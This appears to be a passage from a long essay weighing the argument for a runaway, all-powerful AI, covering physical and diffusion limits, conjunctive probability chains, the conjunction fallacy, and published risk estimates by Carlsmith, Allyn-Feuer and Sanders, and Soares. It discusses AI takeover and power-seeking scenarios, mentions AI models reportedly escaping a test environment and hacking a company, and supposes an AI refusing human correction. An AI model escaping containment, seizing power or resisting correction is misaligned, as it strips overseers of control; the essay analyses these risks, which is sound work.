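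Experiments also take time, and intelligence can save some of it. Suppose a drug needs four two-year trials, and the design of each depends on the previous result. Running them in sequence takes eight years, even for an AI that thinks instantly. If each trial has only two possible results, the AI could instead run every possible follow-up alongside the first trial. That takes 15 trials (1 + 2 + 4 + 8) instead of 4, but finishes in two years. With ten possible results per trial, it takes 1,111 trials. The method fails when a trial produces a result nobody listed in advance, and those are often the results that matter most.

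Chaotic systems set a different kind of limit. In such a system, small errors in the starting measurements grow by a constant factor over equal periods, so

length of a useful forecast = *d* × log₂(largest tolerable error ÷ starting error)

where *d* is the time an error takes to double. If errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds 20 more. Weather is worse than this, because errors at the smallest scales grow fastest. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at about two weeks. Wars and elections may depend on small accidents in the same way, although nobody has measured a doubling time for them.

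But an AI can have power over something it cannot predict. A pilot doesn't know where the next gust will come from but can still land the plane by correcting quickly. Similarly, an AI that reacted faster than its opponents would have an advantage in a crisis that neither side foresaw.

The laws of physics rule out unlimited power but allow a great deal of it. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries several thousand times as much power as people use, so use could double about 13 times before matching it. An AI-run economy would face delays in building things long before it ran out of sunlight.

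### Capability without control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that capability does not turn into power by itself. They divide "intelligence" into capability and power, and argue that people's power has come more from their tools than from their brains. They see AI as a tool that people can keep control of, and they expect it to spread slowly, as electricity did.

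Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, using it in a product, and spreading that product. In an example from the law journal Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Each stage has its own speed limits. An AI can pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out that lawyers' daily work isn't answering bar exam questions. Some limits don't depend on AI's abilities. In their later guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the last century despite the obvious drawbacks.

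This is why recursive self-improvement does not worry them much. An AI can improve its own design, but the barriers to building and using powerful systems lie outside it. For the same reason, they say a disappointing model should not persuade anyone of their view, and a breakthrough should not dissuade anyone from it. That is consistent, but it means most AI news cannot test the view.

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events, and that it will not do so at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think good human forecasters are already close to the lowest possible error. In spring 2025, a team of professional forecasters on Metaculus led the best AI bots by 20 points per question. On questions from May to August 2026, the lead was 0.26 points, a statistical tie,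 as Ben Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the bots should now stall at about the human level, so the next year or two of results should help test their forecasting prediction.

Persuasion matters more for power, since almost every plan depends on other people. The New Atlantis' *AI Can’t Beat Stupid* uses the example of Vladimir Putin's war in Ukraine, which ran into trouble from his own side as well as from the enemy because it is hard to get people to do what you want. A better planner would still depend on the people who carry out the plan.

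The argument from slow diffusion has two gaps. First, it is about people adopting tools at their own pace, and a superintelligence might not have to wait for them. It could work through new companies that replace the slow ones, or break into systems. OpenAI's models have already escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Second, the limits on AI depend on people maintaining them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of these limits "are (and should be) external" to AI, and they call their view a prescription as much as a prediction.

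Second, people may hand power to AI willingly, which would require no war and perhaps no superintelligence. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan himself expects AI to take over most of the decisions of a chief executive such as Apple's Tim Cook. An executive who approves decisions without being able to judge them has only nominal control. In November, Wang similarly warned that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

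### Fast proofs and slow cars

Hanania observes that people who consider AI a normal technology look at market indicators, while people who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to the industry and look at its capability charts. In 2026 the two kinds of evidence have supported different conclusions.

Mathematics moved fastest. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The work needed no laboratory, licence or customers, so little outside it could slow it down. The proof is therefore poor evidence for step 6, because almost everything that gives an AI power over the world needs at least one of those three.

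Driverless cars have spread slowly even though they need no laboratory work. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In November California nevertheless barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. The cars' mistakes explain part of the slow pace, and a superintelligence would presumably make fewer, but it would still need the state's permission and someone to build the cars.

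Geoffrey Hinton said almost a decade ago that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since adopted more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and increased its number of radiologists by 55%, according to Prospect.

Software gives the best measurement of the gap. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not keep up either. If both percentages applied to the same developers, 2.8 times as much code led to 1.3 times as many releases, so releases grew roughly as the fourth root of code. At that rate, doubling releases would take about 16 times as much code. In Altman's equation, by contrast, results grow faster than inputs.

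Still, the fourth root applies to AI that helps with one part of the work while people do the rest. A superintelligence could not make people want more software, but it could also test the software and decide what was worth releasing, so the ratio would probably improve.

### A replacement for "all-powerful"

A more useful version of step 6 is that an AI, or a group of AIs acting together, could outcompete any human institution. This means it would usually beat any government, company or alliance of them in a contest for money, influence or territory.

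Because this standard is relative, several of the objections no longer apply. Chaos, the speed of experiments and the laws of physics limit the AI's human rivals as well. A chess program beats every human player even though it cannot calculate most positions to the end of the game. The remaining objections concern limits that affect the AI more than its rivals. It would at first depend on chip factories and power stations that people run, it would need access that people can refuse, and other AIs might oppose it.

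The weaker claim, that an AI could outcompete any institution, is at least as probable as the stronger one, because an all-powerful AI could do so too. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that an AI could do anything it wanted therefore needs a separate estimate for whether an AI could win against governments. The weaker claim is also easier to check in advance, because an AI would probably outcompete some institutions before it could outcompete all of them. For example, it might run a company that took customers from firms with human managers.

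The two versions also differ in timing. Consensus-1 needs only the weaker one to defeat humanity, but its three months of construction need something closer to the stronger one. If it began with a tenth of the world's current industrial capacity and ended with the equivalent of all of it, its industry would have to double about every four weeks. People usually take longer than that to build a single factory. If its industry doubled once a year, the same growth would take more than three years.

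## Putting a probability on the whole chain of steps

A runaway, all-powerful AI requires all six steps, so anyone who has judged each one still has to combine the judgements. This makes the argument conjunctive. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, the outcome of a conjunctive model can never be more probable than any one of its conditions. The product rule gives the exact figure:

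probability of all six steps = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

The traveller with the connecting train had a 72% chance of catching both trains for the same reason: 80% times 90%.

The rule is exact however closely the steps are connected, because each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened. People sometimes object that the probabilities can't be multiplied because the steps influence one another, but that objection applies only to multiplying the steps' overall probabilities.

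All the factors also have to refer to the same date. By Lindy's Law, a three-year-old trend has a 60% chance of lasting two more years and a 13% chance of lasting twenty, so step 1 has a much higher probability in a forecast for 2028 than in one for 2046.

### What the multiplication does

Suppose each step has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold. Out of 100 possible futures, step 1 holds in 70, and steps 1 and 2 both hold in 49. Adding steps 3 to 6 one at a time lowers the number to 34, 24, 17 and 12. The table gives results for other probabilities and for forecasts that need fewer steps, such as an intelligence explosion that ends in superintelligence (steps 1 to 5).

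| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Steps 1 and 2 | Steps 1 to 5 | All six steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 59% | 53% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 26% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 12% |
| 60% | 36% | 8% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 1.6% |

Someone who finds every step likely can still think the conclusion unlikely, because the probabilities multiply. If there are six steps and each is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole chain is only about 53% likely.

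The result is also very sensitive to the probability given to each step. If one person puts every step at 60% and another puts every step at 80%, they would probably feel that they broadly agreed, but their answers for the whole chain would differ more than fivefold. No evidence can settle which of them is right, because a researcher would need well over a hundred comparable cases to tell a 70% chance from an 80% chance by counting outcomes, and there is no case yet of AI taking over AI research.

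The product is most sensitive to changes in the least likely steps. Raising a step's probability from 80% to 90% raises the product by an eighth, while raising it from 10% to 20% doubles the product. Someone who thinks step 6 is very unlikely and the others fairly likely should therefore focus on step 6, since more evidence about benchmarks would hardly change their overall estimate.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

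People who judge the whole story by feel instead of multiplying tend to rate "A and B" as more probable than B alone, a mistake Tversky and Kahneman (1983) documented in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. "A and B" can't be more probable than B, because every case of A and B is also a case of B.

The best-known example is about Linda, a fictional woman of 31 who is outspoken and bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. The two psychologists asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second was chosen by 85% of them. To test whether the students had taken the first option to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, the psychologists had 119 others rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the longer one higher.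 Training helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the same mistake.

Two other experiments resemble forecasting AI more closely. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half considered an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average was 3.1%.

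In July, 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, did a similar exercise. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14%. The other put the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break at 0.47%. According to *Conjunction Fallacy*, the first group could not have taken its question to mean a break without an invasion, because each person saw only one version.

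Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause leads people to make this mistake. People can easily judge how likely a diplomatic break would be if the Soviet Union had invaded Poland, and that high probability raises their estimate of both events happening. Tversky and Kahneman tested the idea by asking about a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% of students thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a second, unrelated man, only 29% made the mistake.

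The singularity argument is a chain of causes in which each step explains the next, and people are likely to overestimate the probability of that kind of story. A scenario such as *AI 2027* adds an AI with a name, factories on the prairies and a year in which almost everyone dies. These details help readers picture the outcome, but each one can only lower the probability of the whole scenario. The same is true of a sceptic's detailed account of how the AI boom will collapse. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show that something is possible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate its probability.

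Some psychologists think the Linda result arises partly because many people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". That explanation applies less well to the two forecasting experiments, where participants chose from a list of percentages. The mistake also becomes much rarer when people think in numbers of cases instead of probabilities, which is a good reason to picture 100 futures.

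### Ten steps to transformative AI by 2043

The longest well-known calculation of this kind is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). Sanders worked at OpenAI, and the two entered the paper in a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which they set at $25 an hour, and that companies have already deployed at scale.

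| Step, given the earlier ones | Estimate | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
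| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

They tried to make the estimates properly conditional. For example, they think war becomes more likely if AGI is near, because a country such as Russia might fear losing its export markets and military standing to whoever has it. They also expect chip factories and power stations to be built much faster if the world is on course for AGI.

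Three years later, some of the early steps can be checked, and the cost estimate has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that an AGI needing as much computation as a human brain would cost about $1 million an hour to run on 2023 hardware, some 40,000 times their limit. By Todd's figures for renting chips, an AI worker at GPT-5's level costs about 20 cents an hour. GPT-5 is far from doing nearly all human work, and the abilities it lacks may be expensive. But it completes half of the programming tasks that take people three and a half hours, so useful intellectual work evidently needs much less computation than the comparison with the brain suggested.

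Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their 60% for algorithms on four tasks that AI had failed to master after years of effort: walking, simulating a worm's nervous system, driving, and radiology. In 2023 they wrote that Waymo had worked on driving for 14 years without reaching human-level performance. Waymo's driverless taxis are now in commercial service and, by the company's own analysis, have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, though in November 2026 California barred them from the freeways they had been using. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said that commercial success this decade would not surprise them, so the miss is smaller than it looks. Their warning about radiology has held up, as the Mayo Clinic employs more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them.

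The second step, fast learning, has partly happened. They worried that AI might have to learn as people do, by doing one thing after another, and an AI chef can't make a hundred successive attempts at a soufflé any faster than a human chef can. They suggested that simulations, or many copies of an AI practising in parallel, might get around this. Companies now do something similar with reinforcement learning, and it works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each attempt. There is much less evidence of it working in kitchens, and the two-minute time horizon for making coffee is also a bad sign for the robot step.

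The last five steps will remain open until 2043, because a war or a depression could come in any year.

A reader might now raise algorithms to 90%, fast learning to 70% and cost to 90%. Cheaper AI needs fewer chips, so the chip and power step might rise to 85%. With the other six estimates unchanged, the probability of the whole chain rises from 0.4% to about 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders predicted that readers would find it hard to get above 10%. These replacement figures are illustrative, but each is defensible on the evidence of 2026.

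However, their last five estimates multiply to 38%, so on their figures transformative AGI by 2043 would be at most 38% likely even if every technical step were certain. That limit depends on judgements about wars, pandemics and governments, which AI benchmarks cannot improve.

Even a correct figure would not be the probability of a singularity. An AI that did all of a company's AI research for $1,000 an hour would satisfy step 3 without robots, but it would be far too expensive to count as transformative AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly exclude expensive superhuman AGI from their forecast. They also think transformative AGI is rather likely by 2100.

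### Carlsmith's six premises

The other influential calculation is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that by 2070 AI systems will take power from humanity, and that this will permanently destroy most of what humanity could have achieved. The argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion. It does not depend on recursive self-improvement, so its premises differ from the six steps.

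Open Philanthropy then asked other researchers to review the argument and estimate the probability of each premise. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their answers and those of 21 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with the superforecasters' medians and the estimates of two reviewers at opposite ends of the range: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and David Thorstad, whose case against sustained growth is under step 5.

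| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
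| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, from Thorstad's 0.00002% to more than 77% from Nate Soares. The middle two were 2% and 3.5%, but the estimates vary so widely that the median is not very informative.

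The table is more useful for showing where people disagree. Kokotajlo and Thorstad give almost the same chance that such AI will become possible by 2070, so they would gain little by arguing about timelines. They also give the same chance that a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. Their overall probabilities still differ by a factor of about two million, mostly because of two premises. Their estimates differ 750-fold on whether safe systems are much harder to build, and 190-fold on whether damage would grow into a complete loss of human power.

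Two of the overall estimates are higher than the products above them. Some reviewers, including Kokotajlo, suspect that such products are too low. At least part of the superforecasters' gap may have a simpler cause, since the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians.

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that would not fit all six premises. He also rewrote the argument as three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, whose product is again about 5%. The agreement is a weak check, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

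In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Greater confidence about AI progress cannot explain the whole increase, because the product of his original numbers would be only 7.9% even if the first premise were certain. He must also have become more worried about a later premise or about routes outside the six. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. That figure has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to the six premises, so it is not a direct update of the 5%.

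### Carrying ranges through the product

A single number for each premise doesn't show how unsure its author is. When Carlsmith used the lowest and then the highest values he thought reasonable, the overall probability came to about 0.1% and about 40%. He also says his central estimate varies between roughly 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind.

A range for a step's probability shows how much the forecaster's estimate could change with evidence they don't have yet. Someone might put step 4 at 70% today but expect to move to 90% if they learned that small experiments reliably predict what works in large models, and to 50% if they learned that such experiments don't.

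Suppose someone wants the chance that AI takes over AI research by a certain date, which requires steps 1 to 3. For each step they consider 50%, 70% and 90% equally plausible. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 12.5%, and multiplying the three highest gives 73%, but those extremes require every step to be at the same end of its range. A better method is to pick one value at random for each step, multiply them, and repeat many times. Here there are only 27 equally likely combinations, so they can all be listed. In 25 of them the product is between 17.5% and 57%, and the average across all 27 is 34%.

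This method assumes that learning more about one step would reveal nothing about the others. Carlsmith points out that his random sampling misses some correlations between steps. At the opposite extreme, a single unknown fact would determine the probability of all three steps, making them all 50%, all 70% or all 90%.

| | Steps vary separately | Steps vary together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the product is 12.5% | 1 in 27 | 1 in 3 |
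| Chance that the product is 73% | 1 in 27 | 1 in 3 |
| Average product | 34% | 40% |

The average is higher in the second column because each step that happens is evidence that the unknown fact is favourable. Before anything has happened, each step has a 70% chance. Once step 1 has happened, the chance of step 2 rises to 74%, and after step 2 the chance of step 3 rises to 77%. Multiplying 70%, 74% and 77% gives the same 40%. A forecaster who gives each step a single probability can also reach the right answer, but only by raising the later ones.

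The six steps probably lie somewhere between the two columns. A shortage of chips would make steps 1, 4 and 5 all less likely, because it would slow measured progress, limit the experiments that self-improvement depends on and stop an explosion early. But much of step 6 depends on factories and governments, which have little to do with how well AI does research.

The difference grows with the number of steps. If each of six steps is equally likely to have a probability of 50%, 70% or 90%, the average product is 12% when the values vary independently and 22% when all six share the same value. In the second case, the forecaster thinks the chance is 1.6%, 12% or 53%, but doesn't know which.

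## How splitting a forecast into steps can mislead

The product rule is exact, but people make predictable mistakes when they estimate a long list of probabilities to multiply. Some of these mistakes make the final probability too low and others make it too high. The best-known underestimate of this kind comes from an American election.

### Trump's six stages

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at 2%. Silver listed six stages Trump would have to pass: the early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six 50% chances multiplied together give about 1.6%. A month later he had raised his estimate to about 5%, according to New America's *Democracy's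 Revenge*. Trump won the nomination the following year.

One upset can't refute a 2% forecast, because events with a 2% chance should happen about once in fifty times. Silver's figures for the later stages are easier to fault. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance of the nomination, according to the LessWrong wiki's article *multiple stage fallacy*. Silver had given each of the last two stages a 50% chance, which implied only 25% for the nomination. If he had kept his figures for the first four stages but given the last two a combined 75%, his original forecast would have been 4.7% instead of 1.6%.

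Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, point out another inconsistency. All seventeen candidates had to attract attention, withstand scrutiny, win early states and collect delegates. If the same reasoning gave each of them a 2% chance, their chances would add up to 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. An average candidate had about a 6% chance, and Trump was leading in the polls.

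Silver wrote in May 2016 that he had made a big mistake and had not just been unlucky. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes him admitting that the early forecasts did not come from a statistical model. According to *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016), a forum post that quotes him, he thought 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. Trump would still have been an underdog, but with at least five times the chance the six stages gave him.

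### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky made Silver's forecast the standard example of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, and multiplies them to get a small number. Yudkowsky objects that anyone can use this method to make almost any outcome look unlikely, including ones that then happen. He attributes the fallacy to three habits.

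Forecasters don't update enough on the earlier steps. Silver certainly knew that each probability has to assume the previous stages have happened, but to apply that rule he had to imagine being wrong about Trump four times in a row and work out how much that would have changed his mind.

Forecasters also avoid probabilities near 1 because such numbers sound overconfident. The market's 75% in March meant something like an 80% chance that Trump would get enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Those figures might have looked reckless without a market to support them. Someone who never goes above 90% for any step can't go above 53% for a chain of six, whatever the evidence. Splitting each step in two lowers that maximum to 28% without any new evidence. This tempts a sceptic who wants a low answer to list more steps.

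Finally, forecasters treat optional steps as required. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage of Silver's forecast that the sixth, a fight at the convention, never took place.

To handle an optional step, a forecaster has to calculate the probability of each route separately and add the results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for the risk that humans go extinct or permanently lose power. On both routes, transformative AI arrives (*p*₁) and takes over (*p*₂). Either the AI's goals are badly aligned with human ones (*p*₃), or they are well aligned but the AI does not let people correct it (*p*₄).

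probability of catastrophe = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the two routes contribute 12.5% and 6.25% to the total risk, so a forecaster who treated bad alignment as a required step would miss a third of it.

Omitted routes matter more in some forecasts than in others. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound because, for example, someone might build a power-seeking AI out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. But his premises are close to required for him, since he says he would be a lot less worried, at least for the next half-century, if he learned that one of them was false.

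### When the steps have a common cause

Failing to update can do more damage than it seems to. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of a fast world, where AI research is easy to speed up because ideas that work in small experiments nearly always work at full scale and chips are plentiful. Each of the six steps has a 95% chance of holding in the fast world and a 45% chance in the slow one. Before anything has happened, she gives every step a 70% chance, the average of the two.

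The chance that all six steps hold is 37%, the average of 73.5% in the fast world and 0.8% in the slow one. Multiplying six factors of 70% gives 12%, which is too low. The table gives the probabilities she should have multiplied.

| Steps that have held so far | Chance that she is in the fast world | Chance that the next step holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 68% | 79% |
| 1 and 2 | 82% | 86% |
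| 1 to 3 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 to 4 | 95% | 93% |
| 1 to 5 | 98% | 94% |

If she ignores the evidence from the first three steps and keeps using 70% for each remaining step, she will put the chance of the last three at 34%, when it is really 78%. Silver made an error of about the same size when he gave 25% and the market gave 75%.

If step 6 doesn't depend on how easy AI research is, and so stays at 70% in both worlds, the total falls from 37% to 28%. One step can also make another less likely. Fast progress at steps 1 to 3 might frighten governments into stopping the research, or lead companies to slow down together, as Dario Amodei asked them to do in September. Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities would then give too high a total.

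### Whether the method itself is at fault

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should forecast this way. His other example of the fallacy was a blogger's calculation about cryonics, which is freezing the dead in the hope that future technology can revive them. The blogger, jefftk (2016), replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating a revived brain would cost too much, because a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided in advance what probability would make him sign up.

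He accepts part of the criticism. When judging how likely D was, he found it really hard to imagine that A, B and C had already happened, and his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure. But he thinks the method is good in general. Businesses use it when they estimate what share of customers will complete each step towards a sale and multiply the shares, which he thinks works a lot better than guessing the overall rate.

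That is a good defence of multiplying, but it gives less support to long-range AI forecasts. A business can count how many of the customers who reached the third step went on to the fourth, and so estimate the conditional probability from data. No such count exists for companies whose AI has taken over AI research, so the forecaster has to estimate that probability by judgment.

A recent dispute was about whether the blogger Bentham's Bulldog had split a forecast into steps well. In a review of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone or takes control from humanity at 2.6%. He gave a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods do if ordinary training fails, 60% that people see near-misses and shut the AI down, and 20% that it couldn't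 defeat humanity anyway. Multiplying the chances that each of these doesn't happen (90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%) gives 2.6%.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and said he had explicitly conditioned on the earlier failures. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares also works, replied that saying so doesn't make it true. The figures partly support Harms. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than people hoped, so better methods are also more likely to fail. Raising their chance of failure from 30% to 50%, and the chance that nobody shuts the AI down from 40% to 60%, brings the overall estimate to 6.5%.

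Harms also lists routes that the five stages leave out, such as a person using an obedient superintelligence to commit an atrocity. Bentham's Bulldog had considered that risk separately and given it 8%. The 2.6% he gets by multiplying the stages therefore covers only the much smaller of the two dangers he considered, and quoting it as his overall estimate misrepresents him.

Carlsmith seems right to answer Yudkowsky's advice by saying that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better, and that some outcomes require many things to happen. A single estimate of the whole outcome still depends on those conditions, but the forecaster stops noticing them.

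### Mistakes that make the total too high

The simplest such mistake is to leave out a step. People who go straight from superintelligence to an all-powerful AI implicitly give step 6 a probability of 100%. If steps 1 to 5 each have an 80% chance, the probability of reaching superintelligence is about 33%. If step 6 has a 30% chance, the probability of the whole chain is about 10%.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the point to extinction. A harmful process has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors, who live in very different places and circumstances, have to fail to recover. Each of these transitions needs its own argument, and evidence for one doesn't support the whole route. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave a median probability of only 5% to the step from a trillion dollars of damage to a permanent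 loss of human power. Leaving out that step would overstate their total probability 20-fold.

Loosely defined terms mislead in a similar way, because a word can change its meaning between steps. Suppose "superintelligence" in step 5 means an AI that beats the best humans at mathematics and programming, and a forecaster gives this a 90% chance. In step 6 she is thinking of an AI that can out-plan any government, and she gives it a 60% chance of gaining almost unlimited power. Multiplying these gives her 54%. But if the stronger kind of AI has only a 40% chance of existing, there is a 50% chance that only the weaker kind exists. If the weaker kind has a 5% chance of gaining such power, the right figure is 40% × 60% plus 50% × 5%, or about 27%.

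In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere says one of his main reasons for distrusting high estimates is that many of the arguments he first absorbed imagined AI as a mathematically ideal reasoner or a program that rewrites its own rules. Some of the old concerns may carry over to today's trained neural networks, but he isn't sure which. He accepts that an arbitrarily intelligent AI would be very dangerous, but doesn't think this shows much about near-future systems, whose dangers may first appear in milder forms.

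Sempere wrote this in 2023, when he put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 10% and the chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be possible and affordable by 2070 at around 40%. The progress since then is a good reason to raise the second figure, but it doesn't make a vague concept any clearer.

He also worries about which arguments reach people. A small, intelligent community had spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into the case against. Members of his forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics. Full-time defenders of Christianity outnumber its full-time critics and have prepared answers to every common objection, so a newcomer who weighs the arguments may find the defenders more convincing whether or not they are right. Similarly, someone who thinks AI risk is one in a million usually works on something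 else and never writes the best case for that view. Carlsmith admits to a version of this problem, since most of the people he discusses AI risk with already worry about it.

This imbalance doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. One of the forecasters pointed out that defenders of evolution also compiled long lists of answers to creationists. The imbalance has also shrunk since 2023, as critics such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Thorstad have developed their objections at length. But it is still a reason to discount the feeling that one side has an answer to everything.

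Even a correct average can mislead about how dangerous most of the possibilities are. Alex Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that people underrate low-risk worlds when they multiply uncertain probabilities, because one low value is enough to make the product low. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of either 5% or 90%, with a 1-in-5 chance that it is 5%. If the steps vary independently, the average probability that all six happen is 15%. Yet in 74% of cases at least one step has a probability of 5%, and the total is then 3% or less. The effect is weaker if the steps' probabilities share a common cause. If all six are low together or high together, only 20% of cases are low-risk.

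### Soares's many routes to catastrophe

An argument is disjunctive if any one of several routes would lead to its conclusion. Soares says the argument for AI catastrophe is disjunctive, and he considers catastrophe more than 90% likely within our lifetimes. He thinks most possible outcomes are catastrophic, and that people misunderstand him when they picture catastrophe as a narrow target. In his view, humanity survives only if many things go right. A cautious developer has to have enough time, researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, and the organisation that builds the AI has to tell real solutions from fake ones.

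The calculation is therefore the same, except that the steps now lead to survival. If survival needs three things that each have a 50% chance, its chance is 12.5% and the chance of catastrophe is 87.5%. Listing more requirements lowers the estimated chance of survival further, just as listing more stages lowered Trump's.

Soares has anticipated this objection. He agrees that the requirements are connected, mostly through how competent humanity is, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of handling AI competently, and each requirement has a 90% chance of being met if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each requirement's overall chance is still 50%, but the chance of survival rises from 12.5% to about 20%. Soares remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity's record, including its response to COVID-19, makes competence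 unlikely.

A better answer from critics is that Soares's list leaves out a premise. Survival requires everything on the list only if an early AI with bad goals would almost certainly defeat humanity. If people could contain such an AI, or if its failures were small enough to learn from, they could get several items wrong and survive. Sempere saw people around him treat Carlsmith's calculation as discredited because Soares had called the method biased. A low product might come from a biased method, but it might also mean that the outcome really does require several things. Sempere would give both explanations some weight, and he leans towards the second.

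Where the routes begin also matters for the singularity argument. Nearly all of Soares's routes start from an AI capable enough to threaten humanity, so having many routes can't make it more likely that companies build such an AI.

Listing many routes to an outcome can produce the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of *n* independent routes has probability *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Ten routes at 10% each give a 65% chance, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the chance is 18%. People are as reluctant to say 2% as 98%, so a long list of routes can make almost anything look likely. Harms gives an example with years instead of routes. Someone who finds a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence reasonable for each of the next hundred years is committed to a 63% chance that it kills everyone in that time.

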